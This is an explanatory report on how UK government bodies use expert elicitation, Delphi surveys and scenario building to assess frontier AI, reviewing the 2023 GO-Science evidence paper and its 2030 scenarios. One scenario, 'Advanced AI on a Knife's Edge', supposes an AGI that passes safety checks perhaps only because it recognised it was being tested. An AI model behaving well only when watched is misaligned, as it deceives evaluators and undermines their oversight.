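# How governments use expert consultation and desk research to assess the future of frontier AI

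## What expert engagement is and why governments use it

Governments usually consult experts and read the published evidence when they need to know what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do in a few years. They study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and especially models that do not exist yet. Laws, budgets and training programmes take years to prepare, so ministers often have to make decisions before anyone can test the models.

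Expert engagement means obtaining experts' judgement in an organised way, through interviews, workshops, votes, surveys or reviews of drafts. Desk research means reviewing existing papers, data and reports without new experiments or fieldwork. Governments tend to combine the two because published papers lag behind a fast-moving field and experts know things they have not written down.

Other fields faced the same difficulty earlier. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) treat formal expert consultation as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that policy can be based on until researchers have done more work. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns governments against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. With frontier AI, that research is not always possible, since nobody can run an experiment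 now on a model that will be built in 2030.

### The information gap

The people who know most about the next models work for the companies that build them. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and runs the government's foresight projects, made this point in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025), a paper that drew on expert engagement and desk research from 2023. Developers may have a fair idea of what their next generation of models will do and when it will arrive, while outsiders have to infer both. Companies also disclose little about their training data, and experts disagree about how to measure progress.

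Full access would not remove the uncertainty. The Government Office for Science notes that even the builders of these systems cannot fully explain how the systems work internally or predict their next steps with confidence.

Governments also cannot take AI companies' answers at face value. Many of the experts who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) to arrive soon have a commercial interest in the claim, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investment and users. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a guide for health care decisions, call this motivational bias, where an expert with a stake in an outcome may overrate its likelihood, even without a formal conflict of interest. Independent experts lack that stake but know less,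 because they generally cannot inspect the models. A government therefore has to consult both groups and decide how far to believe each.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve decisions, rather than to predict one outcome. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) contrasts it with forecasting models, which project past trends forward on the assumption that the system will keep working the same way. These models become less reliable over longer periods because the system may change.

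Foresight projects usually start by looking for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important to the future of AI and hard to predict. Important factors that are predictable call for action now, while those that could go either way are used to build scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, not necessarily a likely one, that is used to test plans. In the simplest method, the organisers combine two critical uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, to get four scenarios. With more uncertainties, they need a technique such as morphological analysis, which removes combinations of outcomes that cannot occur together.

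Elicitation means using a fixed procedure to ask experts for judgements, often probabilities, so that the organisers can compare and combine the answers. Soares and colleagues use the term only for numerical work and distinguish it from consultation, in which experts discuss a question or check someone else's assumptions.

The statement "AI progress slows by 2030" can serve as a scenario or as a forecast, and the two uses have little in common.

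The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a scenario called "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, few organisations adopt AI on a large scale, the economy gains little, job losses stay within certain sectors, and security measures contain most harms. The office does not say how likely this is. A ministry planning a national retraining scheme could still ask whether the scheme would be worth its cost in such a world, and the answer would be useful even to an official who thinks a slowdown improbable. The scenario would be a bad one if its parts contradicted each other, or if it were so close to current expectations that every plan passed the test. The OECD's version, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces, also gives possible causes that officials can watch for, including diminishing returns from larger training runs and a sharp fall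 in investment.

To be a forecast, the same statement needs a number and a way to check it against the outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert predicted that in 2030, 28% of panelists would say the world most resembled slow progress and 23% would say rapid progress. If 60% of the panel chooses "slow" in 2030, the 28% forecast will have been badly off.

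The wording matters because an expert who is certain that opinion will split, with 28% choosing "slow", holds a different belief from one who sees a 28% chance of slow progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported the same figure as a 28% chance of a slow-progress scenario. A reader objected that the question concerned only which description would best match reality, and by that reader's account the institute agreed to correct the report. A belief that slow progress has a 28% chance is also harder to check, since it is compatible with either outcome and only a long run of such forecasts shows whether the forecaster is any good.

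The form that suits a government depends on what its experts can know. Knol and colleagues recommend probabilities where experts can state their uncertainty in statistical terms, and scenarios where they can describe plausible events but have no firm basis for ranking them. Some organisers use both. For *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, built four scenarios set in 2030 and then collected probabilities on related questions. The workshop had around 20 participants, but each question received only five or six forecasts, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

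### The main methods

The table lists the methods from least to most structured. The times for interviews, workshops and Delphi surveys come from Government Office for Science guidance.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Time | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Open questions to one expert at a time | Anonymous quotations, grouped by theme | About 60 minutes each, plus preparation and writing up | Missing an issue or a dissenting view |
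| Workshop | A list of trends or uncertainties, and a mixed group to discuss it | Ranked uncertainties or outline scenarios | About 2 hours for ranking; at least 4–5 hours for scenarios | The blind spots of a single team or discipline |
| Review of drafts | A nearly complete text | Corrections and changes of structure | No standard length | The authors' own mistakes and confusions |
| Delphi survey | Written questions in several anonymous rounds | A ranking, or a median with its spread | Ideally 3–6 months | Dominant voices, irrelevant talk and pressure to agree |
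| Scored forecast | A question with a date and a clear test | A number, and later a score | Until the outcome is known, often years | Claims too vague for any event to contradict |

A common interview format in government is Seven Questions, which the oil company Shell pioneered. The interviewer first asks what the expert would want to learn from a time-traveller who knew how things had turned out, then asks about good and bad outcomes, and otherwise stays quiet. Most of the strategic issues usually emerge in the first 12 to 15 interviews inside an organisation, and interviews with outsiders then add a different view. The method is weakest at the summary stage, because the person writing the summary decides which remarks matter. The Government Office for Science tells its officials to rely partly on intuition when they make that decision.

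Workshops let participants challenge each other's claims on the spot, which separate interviews don't allow. The drawback is groupthink. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, summarised studies of how committees reach a view. In these studies, the member who talked most swayed the group, and there was no significant correlation between members' influence and their competence on the problem.

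**Review of drafts.** Reviewers respond to a whole argument, so they can catch confusions that no interview question would expose. During the 2026 revision of the UK scenarios, for example, peer reviewers led the Government Office for Science to separate job losses from AI adoption, which it had previously treated as one issue. But reviewers start from the draft's framework and are more likely to revise it than replace it.

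**Delphi surveys.** RAND researchers designed the Delphi method to get the benefits of group judgement without a committee meeting. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire that asks for estimates, such as the year in which a technology will arrive. They summarise the answers as a median and an interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), send the summary back and invite revisions. In later rounds, experts whose answers lie far from the median have to give reasons. The organisers circulate those reasons, collect counter-arguments and ask everyone to estimate again. The experts don't have to agree, and the final report gives both the median and the remaining spread.

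Each feature addresses a problem with committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant speakers, controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk, and a statistical summary removes the need for a compromise. For policy work, the Government Office for Science suggests a version without estimates. In this version, 12 to 16 experts each name about ten issues, choose the ten most important from the combined list, and then score the leading ones.

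The early evidence on how well this works is thin. Dalkey had ten graduate students answer 20 factual questions, half by questionnaire and half in structured discussion. He expected discussion to produce more accurate answers, but the questionnaires did slightly better, although the difference was significant on only one measure. In an earlier RAND experiment, 23 people received feedback before answering again, while a control group of 11 only reconsidered their answers. The control group was just as accurate on the second round, and its answers converged about as much on most questions, so much of the benefit may come from reconsidering one's answers.

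These questions had answers in an almanac. For long-range technological questions, Dalkey could report only that opinions converge, and people can converge on a wrong answer. That limitation applies to AI, where researchers have used the Delphi method repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review by Alon and colleagues covering 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024.

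Scored forecasting is the most structured method. The organisers define in advance what would count as a right answer, then can use a scoring rule to compare each forecast with the outcome. They may give more weight to experts with a good record. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan argues for using numbers because purely verbal statements of uncertainty are inadequate. One reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. The Government Office for Science is more cautious about quantitative forecasts, noting that they can leave out regulation, public acceptance and the effects of combining several AI systems, and that they often overestimate or underestimate technological progress.

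A government in 2026 cannot wait until 2030 to learn which experts were right, so it needs measures it can check sooner. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

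The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete about 50% of the time. Measured by how long the tasks take human experts, this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautions that this does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. Even so, at that pace a six-month Delphi survey may describe models that are out of date when it ends.

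### Whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers

Every exercise, however loose, makes these three choices, and each can change the result without any expert changing their mind.

Choosing whom to consult starts with deciding who counts as an expert. The Government Office for Science includes anyone whose experience is valuable to the question, even people who would not call themselves experts. Morgan's paper raises the possibility that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to support a prediction. The mix of experts can also bias the results. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, concluded that its combination of experts had almost certainly affected the outcome. For frontier AI, the obvious source of such bias is the balance between company staff and outsiders.

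Deciding what to ask experts includes deciding which answers they can choose from. The flame-retardant experts complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but had no box for "I don't know", a distinction they considered very important. Surveys of AI experts go back to the early 1970s, but the Government Office for Science finds them hard to compare because they use different questions and definitions.

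Soares and colleagues distinguish between reaching agreement through discussion and pooling experts' answers mathematically, such as by averaging them. Delphi studies have defined "consensus" as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. Pooled results also depend on the method. Suppose that five experts expect some capability in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2070. The median is 2032 and the mean is 2040. Reporting only the range would give a minister little guidance, because it spans 42 years. If the last expert answers "never" instead of 2070, the median is still 2032, but the mean can't be calculated.

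## The UK's 2023 evidence paper on future frontier AI risks

The UK government published two papers on 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit. The main one, *Frontier AI* (2023), is a discussion paper on what AI models could do at the time and the dangers they posed. The Government Office for Science wrote the other, *Future risks of frontier AI*, to a fixed deadline as an annex about future models. Three years have now passed, long enough to check some of what the office wrote.

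### What the office disclosed about its method

From April to September 2023, the office consulted over 50 experts and read the published evidence. It thanked the experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines". The reference list also shows signs of hurry. More than a third of its 189 entries lead to preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and at least six works appear twice. The office acknowledged the preprints and called them necessary, which seems fair because peer-reviewed papers in 2023 would mostly have described models that companies had already replaced.

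Some of the evidence was even weaker. The office cited only a blog post, which it described as unverified, for the claim that an agent called AutoGPT had built an app on its own. It also had little government testing to draw on, because the evaluations behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* began only in November 2023.

The paper states when the work took place, who contributed and where they worked, but not what each person did. A single list covers people who gave advice, attended workshops or commented on drafts. Fifty interviews would be very different evidence from 50 sets of comments on a draft. The office also mentions over 30 experts from industry and academia who helped with its five scenarios, but does not say how many of them are among the 50.

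The paper has no information on how staff chose the experts, how many people declined to take part, what questions staff asked or whether every expert got the same ones. It also has no search terms for the desk research and no criteria for which studies to include. Without these details, an outsider could not repeat the exercise to see whether it gives the same answers.

A paragraph would have fixed most of this. Counting opinions is harder. If staff held open conversations, some experts would never have mentioned open-source models or data shortages, so the office could not have reported how many of all the experts held a given view on those topics. It could still have reported, for instance, that 12 of the 20 people who raised a topic held a certain view.

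The evidence paper, an annex to the UK government's main discussion paper, may have had less outside review than readers assume. A panel of eight, including Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, commented on the main paper, but only one of them is also listed as a contributor to the annex.

### How it reports disagreement

The office mostly describes the spread of opinion in words. The table lists five examples and what a reader can and cannot work out from each.

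| Wording | Claim | What a reader can recover | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many experts" | An existential threat from future frontier AI is highly unlikely | More than a handful of people held this view | Their share of the total, and what probability they had in mind |
| "most experts we spoke to" | Policy intervention will be needed to mitigate the risks fully | A majority agreed | How many people answered the question |
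| "the balance of opinion" | Open-source models will not catch up with the leading laboratories | More people agreed than disagreed | The margin, and by what date |
| "several at Frontier laboratories" | Some form of AGI is a possibility within 5–10 years | A few company employees took the idea seriously | How likely they thought it, and what they meant by AGI |
| "almost certain" | Frontier models will get more capable over the next few years | The office itself puts the chance at 95% or more | How solid the evidence is |

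The first four examples describe how many people held a view, and only the last gives the office's own judgement of how likely something is. Readers can easily confuse the two. If 30 of 50 experts think something is slightly more likely than not, "most experts expect it" is accurate, but an official may read it as near certainty. The same sentence would also be accurate if 30 experts were sure it would happen and 20 were sure it wouldn't.

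The office defines its likelihood terms, but a reader could easily miss the definitions. At the end of the paper, it prints without explanation the probability yardstick that UK intelligence analysts use. On this scale, "remote chance" means up to 5%, "highly unlikely" 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the scale is meant to ensure that readers understand a judgement as the analyst intended.

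The probability yardstick can make this paper harder to interpret. According to the executive summary, many experts consider an existential threat, which the office defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse, "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, that means a 10–20% chance, which would be alarming. The body of the paper describes the same opinion as "very low likelihood", a phrase that isn't on the yardstick and sounds closer to "remote chance". The office probably meant the lower figure, but it does not say whether the experts ever saw the yardstick. If they didn't, their words can't safely be converted into percentages.

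Many of the paper's forward-looking statements use "could", "may" or "expected", which are not on the scale either. The UK government's guidance warns analysts about such words because they hint at a judgement without making it clear. The guidance also requires analysts to rate the quality of the evidence behind each probability as high, moderate or low confidence, but the office gave no such ratings. Without a rating, readers can't tell whether an analyst called an event "likely" based on ten good sources or one rumour.

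#### Whether scaling is enough

The office heard two views on how today's models might lead to AGI. One group of experts thought that more computing power, data and money would keep producing new capabilities with the existing type of model. The other thought that this approach was bound to reach limits, and that developers would need significant advances in model design, algorithms and hardware to maintain the pace. Some experts held positions in between. The office doesn't say how many people held each view, but it lists four problems that would make the current approach falter and that officials could monitor: a shortage of computing power, a plateau in the returns to scale, a lack of high-quality training data, and slower adoption than expected.

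Evidence since then suggests that the two groups were less opposed than they seemed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was the standard of comparison when the office was writing, scores 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, although Epoch estimates that training it took only a little over a quarter as much computing power. Bigger training runs cannot explain that difference, so better methods must have contributed a great deal. OpenAI also kept scaling, and Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5, which scores 150, took about three times as much computing power as training GPT-4. Since developers pursued scale and better methods together, nobody can say how much progress scale alone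 would have produced.

#### The dates for AGI

The experts' answers on when a first AGI might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. In a footnote, the office says that this was not a large or representative survey, but that the range "effectively highlights the current level of uncertainty amongst experts". For comparison, it cites surveys from 2011 to 2022 in which the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2068.

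The footnote overstates what the range shows, which is only that at least one person said 2025 and at least one said never. Everyone else could have said 2035, or the answers could have been spread evenly over the whole period. A range is also an odd measure of uncertainty, because asking more people can widen it but never narrow it. If the office had consulted 500 experts instead of 50, the range would probably have been wider, even if most of them agreed.

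It is also unclear what each date means. An expert who says "2040" may mean the earliest year in which AGI is conceivable, the most likely year, or the year by which it is as likely as not. The surveys specified the last of these, so readers can't safely compare their dates with the experts' dates. The paper's glossary defines AGI, but the office notes that the experts had their own definitions and expects people to dispute whether any future system qualifies. Even now, the answer "2025" can't be marked wrong, because the paper doesn't record how that expert defined AGI.

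The office thought that a focus on AGI might not be productive. It argued that a model can be dangerous or disruptive while still being worse than people at many tasks, so governments should look at particular capabilities. An official who accepts this has less need for the dates, so it matters less that the range is vague.

### How experts responded

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collects comments from 22 scientists and industry figures. It is hard to use as evidence about the annex because most of them were responding to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech and the papers together. Several praised or criticised "the report" without saying which one they meant.

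The favourable comments were about the summary of the evidence. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called the new report a good summary of the state of AI, though he worried about mixing messages on existential threats and economic opportunity. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London thought the reports synthesised the literature well, but declared that the office had consulted her, so she was partly assessing her own work. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham didn't think the government had exaggerated the risks, and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to find more on near-term harms than he had expected.

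The critics disagreed about the existential threat from AI. Stuart Armstrong, whose company Aligned AI works on controlling advanced systems, credited the government with the "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath said that talk of an existential threat was diverting attention from real problems. His team had found no sign that language models develop reasoning abilities they weren't trained for, and he concluded that making models bigger was unlikely to change this.

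The annex fairly answers both criticisms. Armstrong refers to the main discussion paper, whereas the office itself made the much weaker claim that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, and added that many experts thought the risk very low. The annex also reports the kind of evidence that Tayyar Madabushi relied on, as one position in a debate about whether new abilities really "emerge" as models grow. Because that debate was still open, a summary of it could hardly treat the matter as settled.

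Complaints about scope are harder to answer. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds objected that "frontier AI" leaves out the more specialised systems that companies already sell, even though most of the same risks apply to them. The office agreed that narrower AI also carries risks, but it was using the government's chosen definition and had little freedom to widen it. Mittelstadt called the lack of attention to environmental impact a huge oversight. The office had already acknowledged several omissions in the paper's introduction, where it said that more work on energy use would complement the paper. The caveat is honest, but the paper still gives ministers only a few passing sentences on the subject.

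Liakata wanted a more diverse set of experts, with more academics from language technology and social science. This was the closest anyone in the collection came to questioning the method. None of the 22 contributors asked how the office had counted opinions or what its likelihood terms meant.

### Four judgements, three years on

The office was right in its firmest statement, that frontier models would almost certainly get more capable over the next few years if developers still had the data, computing power, money and skills they needed. The best models' score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 in March 2023 to about 159 in April 2026. Few people would have predicted otherwise, though, so the correct forecast is little evidence of how good the consultation was.

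The four judgements below were riskier. None has turned out to be plainly wrong, partly because the wording leaves so little room for it.

#### Open models would not catch up

The balance of opinion was that open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories, mainly because outsiders could not afford enough computing power. The closest available measure today is the performance of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

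So the experts were literally right, and the gap was not obviously closing. It may be larger than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

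Even a seven-month lag is short for a regulator. While only a few companies can build a dangerous capability, a government can deal with them directly, but once an open model has it, anyone can download it. The government needs to know how long it has before that happens. "Would not catch up" could describe a lag of four months or ten years, and an official reading it in 2023 could reasonably have expected years. For some purposes the gap may hardly matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

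The experts' reasons have held up less well than their conclusion. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with around a tenth of the training computation on Epoch AI's rough estimates. The office had noted that methods delivering similar performance with much less computing power could change the outlook, and this caveat proved more informative than the majority view. It also cautioned that Meta had the resources to compete and kept releasing its models openly. In Epoch's data, however, Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 is available only through the company's own service, and the strongest models listed as open-weight come from Chinese companies.

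#### Autonomous agents needed substantial research

In 2023 AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop of asking and answering its own questions. The Government Office for Science concluded that more capable agents would take substantial research and would need better infrastructure, connections to online tools, accuracy, planning, a working memory and the ability to correct mistakes.

The claim has no date, and its threshold is unclear. In the executive summary, the missing advances are those needed for agents to do more than basic tasks *without* human oversight. In the detailed section, the same sentence describes agents doing this *with* human oversight. This is probably a slip, but the two versions set very different thresholds.

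METR's time horizons give the best available comparison. According to figures that the Government Office for Science later cited, by February 2026 models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and these tasks are more than basic. Developers had therefore passed the "with oversight" version of the test in software within 28 months of publication. Whether they had passed the "without oversight" version is still debatable, because somebody needs to check the work of a system that fails half the time, and success at software doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

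None of this contradicts the office, because the best-funded companies may well have done substantial research in those 28 months. But a ministry that took the phrase to mean a decade would have been badly unprepared, and the text contained no warning against that reading. The UK government's discussion paper, published the same day, said by contrast that advanced general-purpose agents could arrive "in the not too distant future", though it noted that experts disputed the timing. It added that better prompts, tools and supporting software could improve existing models cheaply. This was closer to what happened, although the discussion paper gave no date either.

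#### Language data could run short by 2026

The office relied on desk research here. It cited a 2022 preprint by Villalobos and colleagues, which estimated that demand for high-quality language data would outstrip supply by 2026. The office added that this could hamper the development of more capable models. It listed the vast stock of non-text data and the use of synthetic (computer-generated) data as two possible solutions.

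It is nearly impossible to check whether the predicted shortage of high-quality training data happened, because "high-quality" has no agreed definition and companies disclose little about what they train on. The consequences are easier to check, and the improvement in models' scores shows no sign of slowing. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model gained about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026. Developers of open-weight models also used more data for the size of their models, with the amount per active parameter growing about threefold each year from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. Those figures don't show how much of the data was new human writing, so companies may have run into the predicted shortage and found ways around it.

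The office wrote only that a shortage "could" hamper development, not that AI progress would stall by 2026. The UK government's discussion paper gave a later date for a similar problem, predicting that developers would need new sources of high-quality data to keep up the pace of scaling past 2030. The papers differ slightly in scope, since one concerns language data and the other data in general, but the gap of four years or more still needed an explanation.

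#### Amazon and Apple would join the frontier

The office wrote that a few more companies with talent and large research budgets were "likely" to enter the market within 18 months, which means a probability of 55–75% on the yardstick. It added that these "could include Amazon and Apple", but gave no probability for that claim, so nothing either company did could have proved it wrong.

Amazon did release general-purpose models, called Nova, in December 2024, and Apple introduced its own models that year, including small ones that run on its devices. Whether these count as frontier models depends on how one reads the government's definition, which covers models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" means October 2023, the standard is the level of GPT-4, which many companies have since surpassed. Far fewer companies meet the standard if it rises as the leading models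 improve.

The prediction about new entrants in general came true by its deadline of April 2025, though the office had named neither the Chinese company DeepSeek nor Elon Musk's company xAI. By the end of January 2025, Epoch AI was describing DeepSeek's R1 model as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. xAI, which had no public model when the paper came out, introduced its third generation of models in February.

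## How the UK built its first AI scenarios for 2030

GO-Science's evidence paper of October 2023, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, also included the first short versions of five scenarios for AI out to 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the full versions, explains GO-Science's method and reports what a small group of the public thought. More than 70 experts contributed to the two papers.

Staff did most of the work in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) warns that the rush may have caused it to miss evidence or perspectives. The report's cover is dated January 2024, but the UK government's update log shows that officials didn't publish it until 28 April 2025, when they added it to the summit discussion paper's web page as "Annex C". The log gives no reason for the 15-month gap. The contents page of GO-Science's 2026 revision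 refers to "the April 2024 report", which matches neither date.

About 20 government bodies had helped with the project, so parts of Whitehall knew the material early. Outside researchers lost more than a year in which they could have criticised the method. By the time they saw the material, about a fifth of the period between its cover date and 2030 had passed.

### Two extremes for each uncertainty

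The office combined its usual workshops with morphological analysis, the technique for removing impossible combinations of outcomes. It first used desk research and workshops to list 27 "sub-uncertainties", from the supply of computing power to public sentiment. Staff grouped these into five critical uncertainties and wrote two extreme outcomes for each.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
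|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually, responds to prompts under human oversight and cannot improve itself | An early AGI acts without human input, even in the physical world, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large technology companies own most systems and control access; models need heavy investment and computing power | Start-ups and open-source developers have a bigger role; models need less investment and computing power |
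| Safety | Safety measures lag behind AI, and some critical systems rely on AI anyway | Safety measures keep pace, and people can interpret how models work |
| Use | Few products appeal to people, companies hide their use of AI, and the public dislikes it | AI is part of daily life, companies disclose it, and the public likes it |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources, their rules diverge, and conflict grows | Countries share resources and align their rules, and conflict falls |

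Each outcome groups several features together, so a scenario that includes one of them must include the rest. "Open access", for instance, comes with low investment per model. But Meta, a rich company, was already giving away expensive models, which fits neither end of the scale. The "use" scale has a similar problem because it leaves out AI that people use constantly and resent.

GO-Science calls the extremes "unrealistically binary" but says it needed them to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It added detail back when it wrote the stories. The bundles therefore mattered mostly at the start, when they determined which worlds could be considered.

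The office treated it as fairly certain that frontier models would keep improving, that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, that existing harms would get worse and that online services would use more machine learning. All five scenarios include these trends as background to some extent, so they are a poor test of a plan that would fail if one of these trends stopped.

### From 32 combinations to 13

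Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To shorten the list, the office compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties and looked for pairs that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", because rejecting a pair removes every combination that contains it. This makes 40 pairs to judge, four for each of the ten ways to choose two uncertainties.

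The following illustration shows how quickly this shrinks the list. The two rejections are invented.

1. Suppose that experts decide an early AGI cannot exist alongside open access. With those two outcomes fixed, the other three uncertainties can still vary in 2³ = 8 ways. The experts therefore remove 8 of the 32 combinations, and 24 remain.
2. Suppose that they also decide people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI. That pair appears in 8 combinations too, but 2 of those also contain an early AGI with open access and have already gone. The second decision removes the other 6 and leaves 18.

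A rejection removes fewer combinations when it overlaps with an earlier one. If the first had ruled out early AGI with open access and the second had ruled out early AGI with heavy use, the second would have removed only 4 combinations and left 20.

The office ended up with 13 combinations, which it could have reached by rejecting as few as four of the 40 possible pairs of outcomes. For example, if A, B, C, D and E are outcomes from the five different uncertainties, rejecting A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E leaves exactly 13 combinations. The office may have rejected more pairs than this, but if it rejected only these four, reversing any one of those judgements would have added combinations to the shortlist.

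Readers cannot check those judgements, because the office published neither the rejected pairs nor the shortlist. The office names two techniques, impact mapping and morphological analysis, but its glossary defines impact mapping as a way "to decide which features to build into a product", which doesn't explain how anyone would use it to rule out a future.

The office published the pairs that experts found most coherent, with brief reasons. The experts matched high capability with controlled access, because large companies have the computing power and data, and with low cooperation, because powerful AI could start an arms race. They also matched high capability with weaker safety, because safety measures tend to lag behind. They expected low capability to go with open access, reasoning that open-source developers would catch up if the leaders ran out of breakthroughs.

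The final scenarios often break these patterns. In "AI Disappoints", capability is low but large companies control access and safety is fairly good, whereas the experts had matched low capability with open access and weaker safety. This combination is unusual but possible, so using it isn't an error, but the story needs to explain how it could arise. The office doesn't fully explain this. It writes that slow progress gives open-source developers time to catch up, yet gives the scenario the lowest possible score for open access.

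The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, was more open about the same technique. For its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, it used nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and published examples of those it discarded. It rejected a US–China AI race without AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without such systems. Publishing these examples lets readers dispute CFG's reasoning and catch mistakes. For instance, CFG defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year in its list of factors, but as at least one year in its explanation for rejecting a combination.

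CFG admits that people differ over what is plausible, and that it dropped some combinations because they were less useful to policymakers. The UK's experts surely differed too. The UK could have published the 40 judgements, with a note of who disagreed, in about a page.

### The vote and the five scenarios

Experts then voted to help the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) choose five of the 13 scenarios, which gave them a lot of influence over what officials would later plan for. GO-Science wanted scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". In its 2026 account of the vote, it changed this to "most diverse and informative".

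Neither version is about which futures are likely. An expert could sensibly vote for a future they thought unlikely because it would expose a weakness in government plans. The office doesn't report how many people voted or how close the result was, so readers can't tell whether a sixth scenario narrowly missed selection.

Staff wrote a story for each winner and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each of the five uncertainties. A high access score means AI is openly available.

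| Scale | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents in the late 2020s. The large laboratories take a few weeks to catch up, and in that time there are serious attacks and accidents, as well as advances in vaccines and energy storage.

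The scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is about harm from systems that work as intended. Large companies sell narrow but effective AI that automates much of accounting, IT and transport, and the public turns against it because of unemployment and inequality.

In the Wild West scenario, many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, offer moderately capable AI systems. No single system is especially dangerous, but the police cannot cope with the volume of fraud and identity theft.

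In the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a large company launches what it calls an AGI. Most people have benefited from AI so far, and the system passes the agreed safety checks. Evaluators worry that it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Some of the experts thought this scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

In the mildest scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI systems keep making mistakes, investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most jobs stay much as they were.

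The scores and the office's charts of who uses AI in each scenario both come from staff and expert judgement. The office says it derived the charts from the scenario stories, not from any quantitative study. A safety score of 4 therefore summarises the story, and officials shouldn't use it in a calculation.

Global cooperation never scores above 3, and it reaches 3 only where AI is least capable. This may be partly because experts associated high cooperation with safer systems, wider use and controlled access. Together these make a fairly pleasant world, and the office had decided to leave out such scenarios.

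All five scenarios are short of international cooperation, which weakens one of the office's main findings. The office calls international collaboration a "low regret" policy because more of it would help in every scenario. That is probably true, but the office could hardly have found otherwise with these five. A ministry also can't use them to test how a plan would work if international cooperation succeeded. If a strong treaty already provided for inspections of AI companies, for example, a British inspection scheme might waste money, and testing it against the five scenarios wouldn't reveal the problem.

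### Leaving out policy and good outcomes

All five scenarios are policy-off, meaning they leave out new action by the UK government, but other governments can still act. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, other countries change their rules and some British industries demand the same.

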